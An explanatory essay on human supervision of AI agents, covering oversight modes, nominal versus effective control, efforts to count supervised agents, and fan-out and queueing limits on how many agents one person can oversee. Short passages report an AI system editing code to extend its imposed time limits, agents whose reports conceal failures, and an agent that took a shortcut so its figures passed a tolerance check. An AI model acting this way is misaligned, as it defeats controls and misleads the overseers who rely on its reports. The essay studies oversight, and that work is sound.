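# Can humans keep supervising AI agents as their numbers and planning ability grow?

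## What it means to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act over several steps, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money, without a person directing each step. Supervising an agent differs from checking a chatbot's answer because the agent may already have bought something by the time anyone reads the record of its actions. For example, a shopkeeper might hand purchasing to an agent, telling it in plain language to keep the shelves full and turn a profit, and giving it a company card, an email account, a web browser and access to the stock records. The instruction is the agent's goal, and the card, email account, browser and records access are the tools it uses to get information and act on it.

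The AI company Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025. According to its *Project Vend*, one of its Claude models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The model chose what to stock and when to reorder. It could search the web, email wholesalers (played by Andon Labs), keep notes, talk to customers and change prices. It lost money, most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

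Stock-control software that reorders milk whenever fewer than ten cartons remain is not an agent, because it follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand and anybody can read. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His agent has a goal, a memory, an interface to its surroundings and a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs. An agent that buys stock therefore produces its purchasing policy as it goes, so a supervisor cannot inspect that policy before the agent starts. Foster also separates capability from authority, so being able to spend money does not give an agent permission to spend it on anything that might serve its goal.

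A planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal by predicting their effects. The shop agent plans if it predicts that a hot week will empty the drinks fridge and so orders early from the supplier who delivers fastest. A system can also plan without acting, as when software works out the cheapest ordering schedule and leaves the shopkeeper to place the orders. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) reserves the term "agentic planning" for systems that both make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives and on the basis of a model of the world. This excludes a thermostat and a text generator that only writes a business plan on request. It includes the Go-playing program AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo models only a board game, and it would include a useful purchasing agent. The owner of such an agent has delegated both the job and the judgement about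 how to do it, which *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes as delegating discretion as well as action.

### Four ways to supervise

Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. The shopkeeper can do this in four ways, which differ mostly in when she does the work.

She can set limits beforehand, such as a cap of $500 a day on the card, a list of permitted suppliers and a ban on alcohol. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of the work of oversight has to happen at this stage. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader reviewed each one, she might as well write the letters herself, so she has to say in advance which rules and values apply and which cases the agent must refer to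 her. But limits cover only what somebody thought of. Anthropic's instructions included a rough cap of about 30 of each product, which did not prevent sales at a loss. Limits are also more reliable when the agent can't change them, so a spending cap enforced by the bank is safer than one written in a prompt. Passi and Singh recount that the company Sakana AI put time limits on experiments by its "AI Scientist", and that when an experiment overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

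She can approve actions one at a time, so that the agent prepares an order and waits for her approval, but this slows the agent down. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the rest proceed, so that a query about a new coffee machine would not delay the milk order.

The shopkeeper can watch the agent and interrupt it. Passi and Singh group approval and watching as "real-time monitoring", which is reasonable because both happen while the agent is working, but the two fail differently. If she falls asleep, an agent that needs her approval stops buying, while one she only watches continues.

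Or she can audit afterwards by reading the records, returning what she can and tightening the limits for next week. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) expects this kind of delayed review to become more common, because it scales further than watching live. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds a slower version, in which a system's designer looks for drift across many tasks and eventually retrains the model. But an audit that checks only results, such as a shop's monthly profit, can miss flaws in how the agent reached them. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers at first counted the run a success. When they went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened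 to move at close to the average speed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the purchasing agent cannot place an order until somebody approves it. With a human on the loop, it places orders by itself while somebody watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it places orders and nobody can step in.

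People use the terms loosely, especially "in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace that phrase to three fields in which the person had different roles. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise an attack; and in machine learning, to make corrections that could train the next model. There is also no settled name for someone who sets limits and then leaves the agent to work. Baum and colleagues report that some researchers place this person "over" the loop, while others treat the role as a special case of "on" the loop.

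A single shop can occupy all three positions in a day. Orders above $500 wait for approval, the shopkeeper loosely monitors smaller ones during opening hours, and at three in the morning the agent buys whatever it chooses within its cap. The labels therefore fit particular actions at particular times better than whole businesses, and claims about whole businesses need some care. Andon Labs now runs real shops and cafés with AI agents in charge, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that they operate without a single human decision-maker. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the firm's San Francisco shop, which the agent Luna manages with $100,000 and a corporate credit card. In that article, the founders say that they are "monitoring every interaction". Both statements can be true, because the founders can monitor the agent's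 decisions without making them. Luna's *On Running a Real Business* fits this reading, though it is weak evidence because it is written in the agent's own voice. It says that stock orders go out with no prior human approval and that the agent takes broken tools and strategic doubts to a human "Board". Whether the founders are on the loop or merely auditing depends on how soon they read what they collect. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that they missed at least one mistake, unless they saw it and let it stand for the experiment.

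### Nominal and effective control

A shopkeeper with an approval button has nominal control of her agent, meaning she has the formal right to decide. To have effective control, she needs the knowledge, time and power to change what happens. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that oversight can become mere formal compliance. Passi and Singh think the market encourages this, because a builder can add a confirmation prompt far more easily than a usable account of what the agent has done.

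Effective control has four conditions. The supervisor needs to know what the system can do and where it tends to go wrong. Anyone overseeing Anthropic's shop would have wanted to know that customers could talk the agent into discounts. She also needs to be able to follow what the system does, and a complete log may not make that possible. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. She needs time to judge an action before it takes effect or becomes permanent, and the power to stop or reverse it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends that reviewers have logs while the system is running, and possibly the authority to suspend it.

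These conditions draw on Passi and Singh's list (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) and overlap with an earlier one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. The things they say a person needs for this include causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which declines over a long, dull watch. Intentions matter because a buyer whose bonus grows with the volume of orders, for example, could satisfy all four conditions in the last paragraph and still approve everything.

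Suppose a manager may veto any order an AI agent places but sees only a summary. Every Friday the agent sends her one line, "42 orders, $6,100, all within budget." If the goods shipped on Tuesday, her veto is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to make a difference. If the agent instead holds every order until she has read the line, she has the time and power to intervene, but she can judge only the count and the total. She would catch a week of $60,000 but not an order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Willison (2026), relaying Andon Labs' account, reports that the firm's Stockholm café agent placed such an order. The manager has effective control over total spending and only nominal control over nearly everything else, which suggests that it is useful to ask which errors any supervisor could catch.

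Sterz and colleagues ask only that a supervisor know enough to serve the purpose, so a summary that flagged unusual orders and linked to the full record might well be enough. A lot depends on where the summary comes from. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose reports conceal their failures, so a manager should put more trust in a summary that comes from the bank's ledger than in one the agent wrote.

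An AI agent is supervised when someone is watching or checking it and could notice its consequential actions and stop or reverse them in time. An agent that acts without such a person is autonomous, and autonomy is a matter of degree. An agent that nobody watches is autonomous even if each of its actions is harmless and could be undone. It would become supervised if somebody checked its actions every week and each one stayed reversible for longer than a week, since the checker would still have time to undo them.

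It is easy to overestimate how much extra time supervisors gain from being able to undo an agent's actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and newly deployed code as irreversible actions, and concludes that later review alone is not enough where the remaining risk from such an action is unacceptable. An agent running a shop does at least two of these things all day. Even refunding an order doesn't undo all its consequences, since the supplier may already have turned away another customer. Reversals also get harder as actions accumulate. One order is easy to cancel, but three months of orders may be practically impossible to unwind once prices, staff rotas and later purchases depend on them.

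### Three kinds of growth

People who worry about supervising AI often use "scaling" or "more powerful" to describe three separate changes in agents, which make different conditions for supervision harder to meet.

The number of agents may grow. Suppose one agent places 40 orders a day and a careful reviewer needs three minutes to check each order, which makes two hours of work. Ten such agents would create twenty hours of work a day, and the shop would need about three reviewers. This problem of labour and money may be severe, but as long as the agents do not affect one another, the shop can solve it by hiring more reviewers, provided there are enough people to hire.

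A single faster agent might place all 40 of its orders within one minute. Reviewing them would still take two hours, so the last order would have been out for most of that time before the reviewer reached it. Extra staff help only up to a point, because even 40 reviewers with one order each would finish three minutes after the agent. The shop can make the agent wait for review and lose the speed, or it can rely on limits set in advance and reversals made later.

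Agents may plan better than the people who supervise them, and then even one slow agent can be hard to supervise. Suppose an agent proposes to buy 300 umbrellas in a dry month. The shopkeeper has all day to consider the order and can refuse it with a click, but she cannot tell whether the agent has noticed something she missed or made a mistake. If she refuses every order she does not understand, she loses the benefit of an agent that plans better than she does. If she approves such orders, her control over them is only nominal. More time or more reviewers of the same ability would not solve this problem unless the agent can explain its reasons in a form she can check.

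In 2025, the agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15, a mistake any shopkeeper could see. A year later, Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better at running the machine. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and a vending machine is a small business, but if he is right, the supervisor no longer knows more than the agent about that one job.

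Some researchers expect that as AI agents become more numerous and better at planning, they will come to direct much of the economy without effective human supervision. Others expect AI to remain a tool under human direction despite these changes.

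## How many AI agents there are, and how many are supervised

Whether autonomous agents outnumber supervised ones depends on what counts as an agent. The futurist Mike Walsh predicted in 2026 that there could soon be more AI agents than people, citing ChatGPT and other assistants as early signs. In NDTV's *More AI Agents Than Humans?* (2026), the AI specialist Srinivas Padmanabhuni agrees with the direction of the forecast. But he defines agents as systems that carry out multi-step goals without a person approving every decision, and contrasts them with assistants that only react. He and Walsh could therefore disagree about whether a ChatGPT conversation counts as an agent.

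### What to count

Even with an agreed definition of an agent, people could count the copies running at a given moment, the sessions (each one stretch of work from start to stop), or the individual actions, or they could measure the share of economic decisions that agents make. These methods can give very different answers for the same company.

Suppose a company has a thousand agents that send meeting reminders. Each one runs for three seconds once an hour and sends one reminder, and nobody checks any of them. The company also has one agent that runs all day paying suppliers. It makes ten transfers worth $5 million in total, and the treasurer reviews each one before it goes out.

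| Unit | Reminder agents (autonomous) | Payment agent (supervised) | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Sessions a day | 24,000 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| Actions a day | 24,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Copies running at an average moment | 0.83 | 1 | 45% |
| Money moved a day | $0 | $5 million | 0% |

In the fourth row, a thousand agents average less than one copy running at once. That average equals the number of sessions that start per second multiplied by the average session length in seconds. Here, 24,000 three-second sessions a day make 72,000 seconds of work, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the average is about 0.83.

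The company could truthfully say that nearly all of its agents run without supervision, or that a person approves every dollar the agents move. If the treasurer stopped reviewing transfers and checked reminders instead, nearly all of the agents would be supervised, but the company would be in far more danger.

The best unit depends on the question. Someone planning a data centre needs to count running copies, and someone hiring reviewers needs to count actions. For judging who directs the economy, the relevant unit is the share of decisions, weighted by their consequences, which is also the hardest to measure. Money is a rough stand-in for consequences, but it leaves out consequential decisions that move no money, such as an agent's choice of which job applicants get an interview.

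### Computing power and the number of agents

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the number of AI workers will grow with the supply of computing power. The simplest part of his argument is that a trained AI system is software, which its owner can copy freely, so the number of copies at work depends on how many computers there are to run them. If an AI system can do a person's job, twice as many computers can run two copies of it, and the two can do different jobs.

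The other part is a feedback loop. Shulman looked at a period in which computing performance per dollar rose a millionfold while the research workforce behind the improvement grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of performance and a little over four of the workforce, so each doubling of the workforce went with more than four doublings of performance. If AI systems do the research, each doubling of performance supplies roughly twice as many researchers. That is more than the next doubling needs, so later doublings come faster. Shulman adds that this requires AI to be able to supply the inputs the research needs, because anything else the research depends on will eventually become a bottleneck.

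He told Patel that chip factories were making tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. If each chip ran software as capable as the best human workers and did the work of 40 existing researchers, he said, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. About a factor of four in that 40 comes from the chip's ability to work all 168 hours of the week. The remaining factor of ten rests on the strong assumption that the software has no major weaknesses and matches the most productive people.

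The physical limit is much higher still. Shulman estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that the Earth could sustain about a million watts of energy use per person. A human brain uses 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, that much energy could run 50,000 brain equivalents for every living person. This limit rests on a strong assumption about hardware, and it doesn't indicate when AI could reach that number. Measured in brain equivalents, the present AI population is small. Shulman compares one H100, an Nvidia chip, with one human brain. Ten million H100s would add about an eighth of one percent to the world's eight billion brains.

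Shulman counts the equivalents of human workers, and the number of agents could be far larger or somewhat smaller. He expects that firms will sometimes run thousands of copies of weaker AI systems to match one person. But owners of computers may use some of the extra computing power to train and run larger models, in which case the number of copies would grow more slowly than the hardware.

I think the copying step is sound as a claim about how many agents could run, but some inputs, including supervisors, do not double when the chips do. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he has learnt to run no more than two or three agents at once. If firms insisted on that kind of attention for every agent, the number of people would limit the number of agents, and extra chips would stand idle or do something else. Otherwise, the additional agents would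 be autonomous.

The copying argument can be turned into an estimate. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent's plans, messages and requests to use tools all consist of tokens. So, if the hardware is doing nothing else,

agents running at once = tokens per second the hardware produces / tokens per second one agent uses.

For example, one million chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second would produce two billion tokens per second. If each agent uses 50 tokens per second, the chips could run 40 million agents at once.

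All three inputs are uncertain round numbers chosen for the example. Some chips train new models or answer chatbot questions, so only part of the stock is available for agents. A chip's output depends on the size of the model it runs and how much text the model has to keep in context. An agent that writes code without pause uses many more tokens than one that mostly waits for web pages or people. Plausible changes to these inputs can move the estimate a lot. If 30% of the chips ran agents, each chip produced 1,000 tokens per second and each agent used 100, the estimate would fall to 3 million agents. If the agents in the original example instead averaged 5 tokens per second because they mostly waited, it would rise to 400 million.

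*Our latest work*, an index of publications from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortage would suggest that hardware limits the number of agents, and would make computing power a better guide to that number, since few chips would sit idle. But Epoch AI also reported that month that the leading AI laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so a count of the world's chips would overstate the computing power that those laboratories' agents run on.

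### Published counts

Few counts of AI agents exist, and they use different units. The most direct comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents, counted as running copies, were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, each running copy averaged about 45 decisions an hour, around the clock.

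*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, counted organisations rather than agents. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and defined agents as systems, built on foundation models, that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and a firm with a dozen agents in its IT department can count the same as a firm with ten thousand. The survey is decent evidence that agents are spreading among large companies, but it doesn't show how many agents there are or how many are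 supervised.

The number that people repeat most readily is a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026) reports that he hopes to have 75,000 employees in ten years, working with 7.5 million agents, or 100 per employee. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings* records a looser version from an earnings call in August, in which a company with about 40,000 employees would have 400,000 agents or 4 million. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, and Huang did not say in either case what he would count as one agent. His forecast is not evidence of how many agents there are or will be. Still, Padmanabhuni cited the 7.5 million to NDTV to explain where Walsh's prediction was heading.

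### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Counting supervised agents requires information about people as well as machines. Anthropic tried to collect this information from two sources for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

One was the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message, so the unit of analysis was the individual action. Claude then labeled each call based on its context, including the instructions and the conversation up to that point.

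By those labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

The 73% figure covers cases where a human seemed to be in the loop "in some way", which is a weaker condition than supervision, so the study does not show that 73% of agents are supervised. Claude's labels also overstate human involvement. When the researchers checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right if it had found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, for instance because the text contained a user's message that the software was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The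 estimates can also miss human review, since a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, somewhere that Anthropic cannot see.

The low figure for irreversible actions is only partly reassuring, because nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. No other field made up more than a few percent of the calls, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in finance or law.

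A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. The gap is uncomfortable because mistakes are harder to see in complex tasks, so one might hope for more human attention there.

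The study's other source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

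Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, and I would expect a good programmer to work this way, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Somebody who has switched approval off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions might rise even if total attention fell. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption shows that someone was present, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many mistakes users caught. In the 91% of turns without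 an interruption, we can't tell whether the user was satisfied with the agent's work or wasn't watching.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff might have intervened less because they had less to correct or because they were checking less. The higher success rate suggests they had less to correct, although Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

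Some of the supervision happened because Claude Code paused to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. These pauses bring a person back to the work only when the agent detects that something is unclear.

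The researchers also had Claude score the API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, much like the thousand trivial agents in the example above. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, which seems low for something that can lose its owner's money. Claude may have taken many of the trades for simulations, and the researchers could not tell whether any went through. Only a few groups scored high on both scales, and the researchers suspect that many of the riskiest were security tests.

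These data come from one provider over a few months, and the provider's own model assigned the labels. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Sampling by tool call also overrepresents busy agents. A coding agent that makes 500 calls in an afternoon is 500 times as likely to supply any given item in the sample as an agent that makes one call to book a table. Since Anthropic has no reliable way of linking separate API requests into sessions, nobody can correct for this by converting counts of actions into counts of agents. The study therefore suggests that most actions by agents on one company's API in early 2026 had some human involvement, but it cannot show whether most agents did.

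The company's September figures cover its own research agents, so they are hard to compare with the February figures for its customers' agents. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action on the internal platform before it takes effect and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to more than 21,000 decisions in August. A second system examines records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a human. At August's rate, that is one case for every 4.5 million decisions, although a single case may cover many decisions.

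All 30,000 agents are supervised if an automated monitor counts as supervision. If supervision requires a person, the 50 weekly cases are not enough to cover them, though the employees who set the agents to work presumably also read at least some of what comes back. Mint reports Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. The published figures do not show how closely the human supervised.

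### What a proper count would need

Counting AI agents requires a rule for what counts as one agent. Programming agents can start subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel, so an agent with ten subagents could be counted as one agent or eleven. For supervision, it may make more sense to count all eleven as one if a single person is responsible for them and can stop them together.

The next requirement is an agent identifier, a label that stays attached to an agent's requests wherever it sends them. Without one, it can be impossible to tell whether a thousand tool calls came from one agent or from a thousand. If the shopkeeper's purchasing agent from the previous section carried an identifier, her bank, her wholesaler and the company that supplied the model could each recognise it in their own records. Anthropic points to work by Chan and colleagues in 2024 on how identifiers, real-time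 monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible. It also calls for the industry to develop ways of linking requests into sessions without compromising customers' privacy, since a label that lets several companies recognise an agent also lets them track what its owner does.

An agent's identifier is much more useful if people can look it up in a register. For each agent, the register could record who operates it, which tools and how much money it can use, and who is responsible for checking it. It would make sense to register the agents that a company sets up and record their running copies only in logs, since a copy that sends a reminder might exist for only three seconds. The register would still miss some agents, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no model provider sees the requests. It would therefore probably have to rely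 on banks, online shops and other businesses asking agents to identify themselves.

On its own, a register of this kind would count nominal supervisors. A company could list one manager as the person responsible for 4,000 agents, and all of them would look supervised on paper. To measure actual supervision, the census taker would have to sample consequential actions and check whether a person with the power to intervene looked at each one before it was too late to stop or undo it. Weighting the sample by the money or other stakes involved would give roughly the share of economic decisions that people supervise. It would not show whether the people who looked in time would have recognised a mistake.

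## How many agents one person can supervise

To have a person supervise every agent, a firm has to know how many agents one person can handle. Roboticists faced this problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock. The more trees and rocks there are, the shorter its neglect time. Each robot takes up a fraction of the operator's attention, equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two times,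 and fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For example, if a purchasing agent can work for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of the shopkeeper's attention, it takes up 5 of every 25 minutes. That is a fifth of her time, so she can run five agents.

People sometimes leave out the "+ 1". In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou applies fan-out to the AI agents he uses as a chief executive, and divides neglect time by interaction time without adding one. For the shopkeeper, that gives four agents instead of five. Which number is right depends on whether an agent keeps working while the shopkeeper attends to it. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up. If the purchasing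 agent stops working during its five minutes of attention, the shopkeeper has five agents but only four are working at any moment.

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep productive, not how many she can supervise. An agent that never stalled or asked a question could work unattended all year, so its fan-out would be enormous even though nobody was supervising it. For supervision, neglect time has to end just before the agent's actions become irreversible, even if the agent could keep working productively. If the wholesaler ships ten minutes after each order, the shopkeeper has to check each agent every ten minutes, and she can supervise three agents instead of five.

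### Waiting and regaining the context

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving it instructions. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows. The shopkeeper who returns to her third agent may have to remember which supplier it was bargaining with, and why. If this takes another 5 minutes, each agent needs 10 minutes of attention for every 20 minutes of work, and fan-out falls from five to three (20/10 + 1).

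Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

They count the time spent regaining context as part of interaction time. Wait time covers the time a vehicle spends queued behind others and the time before the operator notices that it needs attention. Wait time is added to interaction time, so 5 minutes of waiting would also cut the number of agents the shopkeeper can supervise from five to three.

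Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned missions, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. The largest delay, which the original formula leaves out, came from problems the operator had not noticed. It averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

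Software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule them seems to have backfired. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Dashboards for AI agents could easily distract supervisors in the same way.

### Whether longer runs help

Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform in August 2026. If each person supervised five agents, 6,000 people would need to be on duty at every hour, which would require about 25,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. The obvious way to need fewer people is to build agents that can work longer unattended.

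If the shopkeeper's agents can work for 40 minutes instead of 20 and still need only 5 minutes of attention, the shopkeeper can supervise nine agents instead of five. But an agent that works for twice as long may also place twice as many orders. If checking them takes 10 minutes, the shopkeeper can still supervise only five agents. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only to the extent that review time grows more slowly than output.

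Some of the attention is probably fixed, such as the time spent recalling what the agent was for, and some grows with the amount of work to check. The last column of this table splits the original 5 minutes evenly between the two.

| Unattended run | Attention always 5 minutes | Attention a quarter of the run | Attention 2.5 minutes plus an eighth of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
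| 40 minutes | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 80 minutes | 17 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 160 minutes | 33 | 5 | 8.1 |

In the last column, fan-out can never exceed nine, however long the agents run. In this case, a person can check eight minutes of work per minute, and the ceiling is one more than that number. The ceiling rises only if the work becomes quicker to check.

A person who reads all the code their agents write can supervise very few of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At 150 lines a minute, an agent would write 3,000 lines in 20 minutes, and a person reading 30 lines a minute would need 100 minutes to read them, which gives a fan-out of 1.2. Agents also spend time running tests and waiting for other software, so the real gap between writing and reading speed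 is smaller, but a person who supervises several coding agents is almost certainly not reading all of their code.

Jensen Huang has forecast 100 agents per Nvidia employee, which would be a large increase in the number each person supervises. If each check took 5 minutes, an employee who did nothing but check agents would have to leave each one working alone for eight and a quarter hours between checks.

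Making agents faster does not help in the same way. Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes with several robots, and when they tripled the speed of the simplest type, average fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89. The faster robots reached obstacles sooner and needed new instructions more often. Danjou similarly complains that if his AI agents worked twice as fast, they would come back to him twice as often. The shopkeeper would not necessarily get less done with faster agents. At 5 minutes per check, she can handle 12 stretches of work an hour, whether they come from five slow agents or three fast ones. She can get more done only if each stretch contains more work or takes less time to check.

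In the maze experiments, making the robots more competent helped much more than making them faster. In one set of races, eight people competed for cash prizes, and fan-out averaged 1.46 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 with robots that could plan a way around nearby ones. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept an average of nine planning robots moving. The simulated robots could do little damage, though. They never crashed, and a person could see at a glance whether one had stopped.

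### When several agents ask at once

The calculations so far assume that agents need the operator's attention one at a time. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out that the simple fan-out formula does not account for queues, and describe models that treat the operator as a server, like a bank clerk, with vehicles waiting in line.

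Take a reviewer who answers requests from agents. Each agent raises two requests an hour, and each request takes 5 minutes on average, so she can answer 12 an hour. Five agents raise 10 an hour and keep her busy 83% of the time. It looks as if she has time to spare, but the requests come at random moments, and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is

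1 / (requests she can answer per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

which is 1/(12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes. An agent waits for 25 minutes to get 5 minutes of attention. With four agents the average would be 15 minutes. With six, requests arrive as fast as she can answer them, and the queue has no stable length. Any time she loses when no requests happen to be waiting is lost for good, so the backlog tends to grow.

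The model is crude. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, for example, the average with five agents would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. But delays rise steeply near full load in any model with random arrivals. People also seem to work badly when they are that busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, the reviewer should supervise no more than four agents.

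In the simplest model, agents also keep working and raising new requests while they wait for an answer. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, there can never be more requests waiting than there are agents. The table compares the two cases. In the second, where agents stop, each one works for an average of 30 minutes between getting an answer and raising its next request.

| Agents | Request to answer if agents carry on | Request to answer if agents stop | Agents working on average if they stop |
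|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 3.2 |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 3.8 |
| 6 | no stable average | 11 minutes | 4.4 |
| 10 | no stable average | 22 minutes | 5.7 |

If agents stop to wait for answers, the queue stays under control but the agents spend time idle. The reviewer gives 12 answers an hour, and each answer lets an agent work for half an hour, so even a hundred agents could not do more work than six working continuously. Ten agents do the work of fewer than six. The fan-out formula gives seven agents here (30/5 + 1), with six working and one in front of the reviewer. Because requests arrive at random, only about five of the seven would be working at a time.

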